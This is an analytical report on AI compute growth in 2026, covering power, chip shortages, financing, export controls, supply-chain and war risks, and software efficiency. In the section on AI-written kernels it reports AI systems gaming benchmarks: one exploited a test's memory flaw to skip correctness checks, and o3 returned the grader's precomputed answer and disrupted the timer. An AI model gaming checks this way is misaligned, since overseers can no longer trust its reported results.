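Epoch AI estimated that each building at Abilene has 147 MW of facility power, based on six sources whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW. The method also lets Epoch check progress on Stargate, the $500 billion programme that is supposed to give OpenAI more than 9 GW by 2029. In April 2026 only 0.3 GW was running, all of it at Abilene. By late November the site had 824 MW of IT power, or roughly 1.2 GW with cooling.

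Epoch's power estimates can be far off when it misidentifies the cooling equipment. It first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

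In early December 2026 the explorer covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch gets that share by comparing the sites in the explorer with the chips that suppliers have sold, so it can't tell whether the missing chips are in small data centres or not yet installed.

### Do chips or power set the limit?

In early 2025 many analysts thought electricity would hold AI back. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called access to power "by far the most pressing need". It argued that the US power system had essentially no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centres would need a new gigawatt of generation. OpenAI, which wanted government help with power, partly funded the research.

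*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also describes power as the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. A company short of power can end up with GPUs it has paid for but can't plug in. But CNAS argues that by May 2026 chip production had become the tightest limit and would probably remain so for at least another year.

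OpenAI's managers can judge whether chips or power is the bottleneck better than TSMC and other suppliers can, because they have to buy both. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in March that the bottleneck was memory and that "it's been power in the past". CNAS says the bottleneck differs between companies, depending on the contracts they signed earlier.

Bajarin disagrees with CNAS. In June 2026 he ranked the constraints outside the chip as the hardest, though his firm published only a summary and sells the full ranking. Both views can be true for a while. A company short of chips overall may still have one campus waiting for an electrical transformer, and it can use the chips meant for that campus elsewhere.

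Many people who worry about power think the US generates enough electricity but can't deliver it. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) makes that case. The CFR article cites a Duke University study which found that US grids could take roughly 100 GW of new data centres without new power plants or lines. The apparent conflict with CSIS comes from looking at different hours. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year, and have spare capacity the rest of the time. The Duke figure holds only if data centres cut their grid use in those few peak hours, by running backup generators or pausing some work. If they draw full grid power all year, CSIS is closer to the truth.

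Others argue that AI companies can pay to get around grid constraints. Epoch argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, and its cost figures show why buyers would pay more to avoid waiting. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, a 1 GW facility running at 70 percent of capacity uses about $490 million of electricity a year. The facility costs $30 billion, or $6 billion a year when spread over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total yearly cost by only about 8 percent, while leaving the chips idle for a year would waste about $4 billion worth of their working life.

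A developer can afford to buy expensive on-site power or batteries, or to pay another customer to use less power. Paying more does less to relieve shortages of transformers and turbines, because when factories are full, a higher bid mostly moves one buyer ahead of another. Over several years, though, high prices should lead manufacturers to build more factories.

Late 2026 still looks more like a shortage of chips than of data centres or power. TSMC remained short of 3 nm wafers, memory makers had sold out years ahead, and TSMC checked its customers' data centres and power and found them on course. The delays at New Carlisle and Cedar Rapids suggest the opposite, but Epoch's dates don't show whether those sites were waiting for power, construction or chips. An analyst could tell which is scarce by looking for unused stock. A growing stock of undelivered or uninstalled chips would mean that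 sites are the problem, while finished, powered halls without racks would mean that chips are.

Power could become the tighter limit again in 2027 or 2028. If sales of new compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in 2027 would need around 60 GW, nearly twice what those sold in 2026 need. Chip factories probably can't expand that fast, which would keep the figure lower. CNAS also points out that each shortage affects the next. A company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then build less capacity.

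## Judging whether money, trade controls or conflict will interrupt the build-out

A forecast built from factory schedules and power capacity assumes that buyers keep paying, governments let parts cross borders and no war closes a factory. If one of these assumptions fails, how soon the loss arrives matters as much as its size. Chips on order would probably keep arriving for months after investors lost confidence, but a stoppage at Korea's memory plants would cut chip sales within about a quarter.

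### Who pays for the chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI put worldwide AI capex, then approaching $1 trillion a year, at the equivalent of 3 percent of US GDP. It also found that capex was consuming most of the hyperscalers' operating profit. Epoch AI put investment within the United States in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

Epoch expected the five largest hyperscalers to start spending more on capex than their operations bring in during the third quarter. Once they do, they have to run down savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. If capex equals operating cash flow in 2026, then grows 70 percent in 2027 while cash flow grows 25 percent, they would need these sources to fund about a quarter of their 2027 capex.

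Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue (the current rate multiplied up to a full year) is less than a tenth of yearly capex. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. The comparison with capex is somewhat unfair, because the machines last for years and other customers use many of them. Google Cloud took in $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had a backlog of over $460 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). The backlog equals nearly six years of revenue at that rate.

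Depreciation delays the effect of this spending on profits. A company that buys servers spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, rather than subtracting it all from the first year's profit. If a company spends $100 billion, $170 billion and $289 billion in successive years, and writes off each purchase over five years, it records only $112 billion of depreciation in the third year. If it then holds spending at $289 billion a year, depreciation keeps rising for another four years, reducing profits long after spending has stopped growing. If the servers were written off over three years instead, the third-year charge would be $186 billion.

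A chip's useful life depends on how long it can earn money. So far, old chips have stayed in demand. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), quotes Nvidia executives saying that much of the company's six-year-old Ampere generation was sold out in the cloud. Google said its eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. But both companies were speaking during a shortage, and a glut would reduce demand for old chips first.

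### A supplier that backs its customer's debt

Some chip sellers help their customers pay. Alphabet sells TPU capacity to Anthropic and is also one of its investors. In another version the seller promises to cover part of the customer's debt, which is how Anthropic is getting more than 1 GW of TPU systems. Epoch traced the money:

1. Funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks, commit $34.5 billion of loans to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal.
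2. AI XPV Platform buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what is still missing on $30 billion of the loans, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom puts up no cash at the start, and it gains from the sale of the racks. Its promise makes the loans cheaper. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on $24 billion that Broadcom backs and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, since the cheaper loans also get repaid first. (The remaining $6 billion, also backed, costs one percentage point more than US government debt.)

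If Anthropic's lease payments repay all the debt over five years at about 6 percent interest, they come to roughly $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but only about a sixth by May 2026. The lenders took a large risk by relying on Anthropic's revenue to grow, and so far it has grown.

The weak point is that if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to pay when demand for AI was probably poor, the racks would fetch little and its own chip sales were falling. Google has taken on a similar risk by backing the rent on five data centres for Anthropic. The developers of those data centres borrowed another $15.2 billion.

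Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It makes a good case for 2026, but that case concerns a single borrower in an extraordinary year.

OpenAI has the larger bill. It forecast internally that it would have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In 2025 it paid $16.3 billion for capacity that averaged perhaps 1.25 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 12 GW would cost about $156 billion a year. OpenAI had been tripling its revenue each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that continued from February 2026, annualised revenue would reach about $190 billion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for the compute with little left over. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach about $90 billion, and investors would have to fund the rest.

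OpenAI mostly rents its computing capacity, so its cloud partners raise the money for construction and OpenAI pays them over time out of revenue and new funding. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone also want to repeat the Anthropic deal for more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028, with OpenAI among the customers. At the Anthropic deal's price, the racks alone would cost up to $700 billion.

### Will longer lead times slow investors down?

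Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that compute growth would soon slow, even if AI kept improving. Their reasoning starts from uncertainty. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to scale up perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide again. Each round takes longer than the last because bigger projects have to wait for slower things:

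| Lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million – $1 billion | Chip deliveries | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major fab upgrade | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

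That works out to about one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, that would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Allowing for the longer lead times, Edelman and Ho moved the date to about 2035.

Less than two tenfold steps of growth can cause a five-year delay because the delays in each round add up. If lead times lengthen by a year per tenfold step, growth of 2.2-fold, about a third of a step, makes each yearly round take 0.34 years longer than the one before. The first round overruns by 0.34 years, the second by 0.68, and so on, so the total over five rounds is 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 5.1 years. If lead times lengthened by only four months per tenfold step, which they also consider plausible, the delay would be under two years.

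Compute spending sped up in 2026 instead of slowing as expected. OpenAI planned to triple its spending, which exceeded the 2.2-fold growth that was expected to slow. Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Revenue from existing data centres was rising so fast that investors didn't need to wait for new ones to show returns. The labs also avoided some of the wait for construction by renting machines that other companies had already built, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

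The argument works better for suppliers further up the chain, such as TSMC, which budgeted cautiously after ChatGPT. Edelman and Ho also expected some delay before a slowdown reached the models, because labs could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. The labs may well slow down, but probably when they can no longer take over compute from others, rather than when their spending passes a certain size.

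### Bubble or shortage?

People who fear a bubble point to the gap between capital spending and AI revenue, the growing need for outside money and the reliance on a small number of customers. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that tiny changes in monthly growth compound until the range of outcomes one to two years ahead is "really, really wide". Labs have to commit to compute about that far ahead. The Asia Group, a consultancy, warns that private lenders have concentrated their risk in data centres, and that even a modest rise in borrowing costs could make investors rethink hundreds of billions of dollars of projects on which construction hasn't started.

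Higher interest rates alone look too weak to interrupt the build-out. An extra percentage point on a $30 billion facility financed entirely with debt adds $300 million a year in interest, compared with $6 billion in annual depreciation. It would matter far more if lenders refused to lend at any reasonable rate.

The Information called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the build-out costs up to $50 billion per gigawatt. These smaller cloud companies don't have a hyperscaler's cash flow, so capital may be the tightest limit for them but not for the industry as a whole.

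Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy institute, writes that the danger is instead too little supply. She says demand for computing power has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but that figure matches the growth of training compute for frontier models, which doesn't measure demand from paying customers. Better evidence is that Anthropic's paying users have faced usage limits and outages, which Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes to a lack of servers. The blogger Martin Alderson thinks most data-centre delays come from shortages of power, memory and building workers, and that reporters mistake these delays for a loss of confidence among investors.

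Both sides can be right for a time, since investors' money can itself create a shortage of chips. Rental prices for older chips are the best way to separate the two. The median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, when it should have been falling. An H200 costs around $30,000, or about $41,000 if its share of the server adds 38 percent, as for the H100. Rented out 80 percent of the time, it has to earn $1.20 an hour to recover that in five years, or $2.00 in three, before power, buildings and interest. (Large customers probably pay less than the on-demand price.)

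If rents stay well above those levels while several large sites open, there is enough demand to absorb the new capacity. If they fall towards $2 and chips stand idle, the industry has overbuilt. High rents would be less reassuring if labs were paying them mainly with investors' money, so it also helps to check how much of labs' compute bills customer revenue covers.

A crash would reduce compute slowly. Chips in data centres would keep running, perhaps for a new owner who bought them at a lower price. Buyers could cancel chip orders, which would probably lower sales two to four quarters later. Dropping projects that haven't broken ground would reduce capacity one to four years later, and cancelling fabs would reduce chip supply around 2030.

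### What trade controls do to the total

US export controls mostly change who gets the chips. In December 2024 the US government restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM from Korean companies. This hurt Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, more than any limit on finished chips could, because Chinese memory makers can't yet replace the imports.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, which makes its total compute output about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Chinese HBM production should narrow the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to nine times, so its total output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Huawei plans to stack its logic circuits vertically to make up for older manufacturing processes, but its first AI chip made this way won't arrive until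 2030.

Other estimates of China's output are somewhat higher but still tiny. IFP estimates that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies about 250,000 H100 equivalents, or under 1 percent of expected world sales. Huawei's target of 600,000 Ascend 910C chips fits that figure if each chip is equivalent to about 0.4 of an H100.

One Huawei site shows how much power and money these chips require. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100e, or 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2. The site needs 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, about two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. It cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when the largest US sites may have more than 3.5 million.

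China also has foreign chips. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of around 2 million H100e, a tenth of what the industry had sold worldwide.

### Licences for the H200

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell chips to China, up to the level of the H200. Exports of a chip can't exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States, which IFP estimates would allow between 817,000 and 1 million chips. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million. Applicants must certify that the sales won't delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers. Beijing must also approve the imports, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s in early March while it waited. About two weeks later, Nvidia CEO Jensen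 Huang said production would restart.

IFP argues that Nvidia can't meet the certification for newly made H200s. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3E and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so if the supply of memory is fixed, 100,000 H200s cost 75,000 B200s. By IFP's count the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. (With Epoch's conversion rate for the B200 it would be 1.9 times.)

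Making a million new H200s would have only a small effect on the world's total AI computing power. It would displace B200s equivalent to up to 1.9 million H100s, for a net loss of up to 0.9 million H100 equivalents, or about 3 percent of expected 2026 sales. If Nvidia first sold the 700,000 H200s it had in stock, the net loss would be about 1 percent.

That stock is also the best reply to IFP, which concedes that the public evidence that US buyers want it is weak. Quarterly sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025. The argument about new chips also weakens as Nvidia moves to Rubin, which uses HBM4 and a 3 nm process. IFP answers that TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 percent of their machines and that two of the three memory makers build HBM3E and HBM4 dies on the same process. Both points are true, but suppliers plan production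 far ahead, so moving capacity takes longer than handing over a finished memory stack. IFP expects this kind of displacement mainly if H200 orders continue for a long time.

Others object that controls push China to build a rival industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips already serving popular models and starting to train them. But Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for domestic ones is unreliable, according to Epoch AI. Selling H200s to China would take some business from Huawei but have little effect on its output while memory, not demand, limits how many chips it can make. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 at the earliest, though 3 million is about three times what the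 rule seems to allow.

A refused licence cuts Chinese supply at once, apart from stockpiles and smuggling. Elsewhere, buyers may get slightly more.

### Inputs that come from one place

The greater physical danger is losing a supplier that nobody can replace. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. Cloud services score 1,410, below the 1,800 mark above which US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated.

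The last column below combines the index with the production lags from earlier sections:

| Input | Main location | HHI | If supply stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | about 10,000 | Chip output stops growing after 14–18 months |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | 8,100 | Chip sales fall after about two months |
| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan | not available | Chip sales fall after about ten weeks |
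| HBM | South Korea | 4,174 | Chip sales fall after about two months, plus any stocks |
| Gallium | China | 9,804 | Chip output falls once stocks run out |

A war or blockade that closed Taiwan's fabs would be by far the worst case. Labs would keep the compute they already have, but the world's stock would soon almost stop growing. If it happened in January 2027, the industry would have sold around 50 million H100e and might finish another 7 or 8 million from parts already made. Factories in Arizona and Japan would help only a little before 2028. Judging by TSMC's schedules, replacing the rest of the lost capacity would take most of a decade at the normal pace of construction.

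Price matters much less than availability for materials such as gallium. In Akimitsu's framework, a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 percent times the input's share of that cost. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is close to zero, so even a tenfold price rise would hardly matter to the buyer, but being unable to get any would. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

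### The Iran war as a test

The war that began on 28 February 2026 tested this reasoning. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), from April, assessed the risks of a long closure:

| Part of the supply chain | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
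| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabs in Asia | Low | Critical |
| Data centres in the US | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | High | Medium to high |

Fabs looked safe because they can outbid almost anyone for electricity. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas, and TSMC alone uses about 8 percent of the island's power. But TSMC's 2024 electricity bill was only about $3 billion, under 3 percent of its revenue. Epoch thought power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production, while gas prices in Asia had risen about 70 percent.

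Helium was the harder case because fabs use it to cool wafers and it has almost no substitute. Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea said in the spring that its reserves would last through June.

The war lasted longer than that. The United States and Iran signed a ceasefire memorandum in June, but US strikes resumed on 8 July. By late August, Qatar's already limited gas shipments had nearly stopped after an attack on a tanker, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Rewrites Its Gas Playbook With Old Tankers and New Tactics* (2026). Shipments then partly recovered. UA.News' *31 LNG tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz, most from Qatar* reports that Qatar exported 2.7 million tonnes of LNG in October, still less than half of February's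 6.2 million. In late November, satellite images showed activity at 9 of the 14 production lines at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, the most since the war began, according to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất*.

Chipmakers got through the helium shortage by buying elsewhere. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. US exports rose 70 percent and spot prices tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a chemist who follows the shortage said in November that she had heard of no plant closures. TSMC raised its sales forecast in October, which suggests it was not running out of helium.

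Epoch's judgement about fabs has held up so far. Some risk remains because suppliers have been drawing on underground helium reserves and Qatar expects repairs at Ras Laffan to take at least three years. A helium shortage would reduce chip output only after those reserves ran down, and it would probably affect medical scanners and party balloons first.

The war could still slow AI by making it harder to finance. Higher oil prices can raise inflation and interest rates, as The Information pointed out in March. Iran has struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI that is eventually meant to reach 5 GW. The Middle East Institute finds that Gulf governments have less cash but are still committed to their AI plans. If they did pull back, the effect would be felt over years, mainly by labs that raise money in the Gulf. Epoch estimates that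 the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, a few percent of what the industry spends.

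## Counting what software tools add to the same chips

A lab can get more compute without waiting for chips from TSMC, a new substation or a loan if its software makes better use of the chips it already has. The H100e measures a chip's peak speed, which no real program sustains. Chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for engineers to restart a run after a failure.

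Engineers measure the loss as utilisation:

utilisation = operations the model needs per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

Utilisation excludes operations that the software repeats. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which required 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training took 30.8 million H100-hours. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 35 percent. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent during training. Restarts and later training stages probably explain the difference.

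If a lab with 100,000 H100s raises its utilisation from 35 to 45 percent, it gets 45 ÷ 35 = 1.29 times as much computing from them. That is equivalent to buying 29,000 more chips, which would cost about $700 million at $25,000 each. The lab can't repeat this many times, because utilisation can't exceed 100 percent and two more gains of the same proportion would take it to 74 percent.

The peak also has to be for the same number format as the utilisation figure. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and its H100e rating uses the 8-bit peak, so 35 percent of its 16-bit peak is about 17 percent of that rating. A forecaster who multiplies H100e by a 16-bit utilisation figure will get twice as many operations as the lab performs.

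### How each tool saves time

Many of the best kernels save time by moving less data. In attention, a model compares each token with the others. For 8,000 tokens, a simple program calculates 64 million scores, writes them to HBM and reads them back, many times in every layer. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, splits the work into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory on the logic die. It keeps running totals, so it gets the same answer without storing the full table of scores. On eight A100s, with inputs of about 1,000 tokens, it trained GPT-2 up to 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's code, but only about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's better-tuned Megatron code.

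Few researchers write kernels by hand. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, includes libraries of ready-made kernels and gives experts close control of the chip. Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, looks like ordinary Python and manages much of the memory automatically. Google's XLA compiler works on a whole model and merges neighbouring steps, so that intermediate results don't go out to memory and back. TensorFlow's developers credit XLA with a roughly sevenfold speed-up on one training benchmark with eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. PyTorch 2 also merges steps and generates Triton kernels. Its developers found that it sped up training by an average of 43 percent across 163 open-source models on an A100. A frontier lab that has already tuned its code would gain much less.

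Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers at least doubles the rated speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Akamai, a cloud company, got 1.32 times the output when it made that change on an RTX Pro 6000 serving a 49-billion-parameter model. Using fewer bits also causes rounding errors, so a lab has to check that its model hasn't become worse.

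Batching means serving many requests together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Time within which 90% of requests get a first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
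| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

Total output rises 61-fold, but users wait nine seconds for a chatbot to begin its answer, which few would accept. Goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within set time limits, is therefore a better measure of how much service an operator can sell from the rack. TaiChi, a research system for scheduling requests, reportedly raised goodput by up to 40 percent over the best existing arrangements.

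Caching stores the work a model has already done on a conversation. It matters most for agents, which return to the same long context at every step. If that context has been dropped to make room for other users, the chip must process all of it again. Ordinary monitoring software will still show the chip as fully busy, as the storage company WEKA points out in *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026).

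WEKA tested its own product with the cloud company Nebius, on eight B300s serving 512 coding sessions for eight hours. Storing old context on shared solid-state drives gave 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour as using HBM alone. Without the drives, 60 percent of the input the chips processed was input they had already processed before. Removing that repetition could multiply output by at most 2.5, even if the chips did nothing but read input, so something else must have contributed. The baseline may have been unusually weak, or the drives may have let the chips run larger batches. The drives are also extra hardware, so the gain is only partly due to software.

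Some software improvements shorten the wait for a response without necessarily raising output. In *How I massively improved my AI inference performance without buying new hardware*, Ben Shabat (2026) describes cutting the time to the first token from 995 to 287 milliseconds on 16 H200s by changing how the system sent requests to them.

In large training clusters, networking software is designed to send results between chips while they are still calculating, so that fewer of them stand idle. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55 percent utilisation when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs in 2024, 1.34 times Megatron's utilisation. Part of that gain came from changes to the model and the training method.

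New chips often perform well below their potential at first. Nvidia claims that updates to its serving software made the GB200 up to five times as fast in four months, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). The largest gain was for work that needs quick responses. Software updates come so often that SemiAnalysis reruns its public benchmark every night.

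### What Epoch's inference index measures

Epoch AI found that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the remaining factor of 1.8 comes from hardware rather than better serving software.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, Epoch, 2026) introduces an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The index credits a chip for supporting shorter number formats but doesn't account for how mature its software is.

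With the H100 set to 1, published ratios imply roughly these scores:

| Chip | 8-bit speed | Modelled agentic capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 3 |
| B300, in groups of 8 | 2.5 | 13 |
| GB300, in groups of 72 | 2.5 | 25 |

The H200's larger and faster memory alone triples its score. Connecting 72 chips closely instead of 8 nearly doubles the score again. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that memory size matters so much for agents because a chip can't take on more requests once its cache is full, even if its arithmetic units and memory connection have spare capacity.

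Measurements on real machines support this. Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A server with eight H200s has only 1.1 terabytes of HBM, which helps explain why SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia's Hopper generation struggled to serve the model. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, the GB300 produced 4.7 times as many tokens per chip as the B200, although both have the same 8-bit speed. That ratio is for one speed setting, 72 tokens per second per user.

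The growth in total capacity came mostly from buyers switching to such chips. By mid-2026 the Blackwell family supplied 73 percent of agentic capacity but only half of 8-bit compute, so each unit of its 8-bit compute provided 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as a unit on other chips.

Nexithon Technologies credits serving software with part of the 4.6-fold growth. That can't be right if the index leaves software out, as iXBT reports. Software's share of the 1.8 would then be close to zero, and any improvement in serving software would come on top of it. The one overlap is short number formats, which do nothing until programmers use them. The index can also overstate the output users get. When Epoch tested it with Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the modelled output.

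The hardware bonus is already shrinking. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If 8-bit sales grew by their usual factor of 2.5, the bonus on new chips was about 1.3, not 1.8. Epoch expects growth to slow further, because the GB300 has eight times the agentic capacity of the H200, but Vera Rubin has only 2.2 times that of the GB300.

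### Code that AI writes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has Gemini models propose changes to a program, tests each version and builds on the best. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's servers, and the rule recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. That figure covers ordinary servers too, so it isn't a direct measure of added AI chip capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one of Gemini's matrix-multiplication kernels 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

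The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent follows from Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If a kernel takes 20 percent of a training run and becomes twice as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would be only 1.25 times as fast. Google's figures are a 23 percent faster kernel and a 1 percent shorter run. A kernel that is 23 percent faster takes 19 percent less time, so it must have taken up about 5 percent of the original run.

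Independent tests of AI-written kernels showed modest results at first. When Stanford researchers introduced KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, in early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch's standard code on fewer than 20 percent of them. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, soon got an average speed-up of 1.8 times by giving models more attempts and better feedback. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better on both tests.

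AI systems that write kernels have also found ways to cheat. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals, then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test to avoid the check for correct answers. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a fast kernel, wrote code that returned the answer the grader had already calculated and stopped the timer from measuring properly. Less blatant tricks include writing code that works only for the tested input sizes, or comparing it with a slow baseline. A large reported speed-up deserves little weight until someone has rerun the kernel on new inputs and then inside a full training run.

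Anthropic's self-reported results are the most dramatic. It asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

This is good evidence that the models have become better at optimising code, but frontier training won't become 52 times as fast. Unless the new code does fewer operations or uses lower-precision numbers, a 52-fold speedup requires the original to have run at less than 2 percent of the attainable speed. Under the same condition, a lab already at 40 percent utilisation can make its training at most 2.5 times as fast. AI-written code may matter more for the many research programs that nobody has had time to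 tune.

### CUDA and its rivals

CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. A company that moves to another supplier has to replace its custom kernels, and its engineers have to learn new tools and find new bugs. For a small developer, that work can cost more than cheaper chips would save.

The largest labs are less tied to Nvidia. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses Trainium and TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. These labs buy so much compute that a team of kernel engineers soon pays for itself. AMD is also catching up on some workloads. In SemiAnalysis's tests of Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X gave more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 when a request took 40 to 60 seconds from start to finish. But the MI355X ran AMD's own serving software, ATOM, while the GB300 ran vLLM, a general-purpose program. Many customers use vLLM, and AMD had not yet moved its improvements into it. If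 AI gets good at translating kernels, switching suppliers will become even cheaper.

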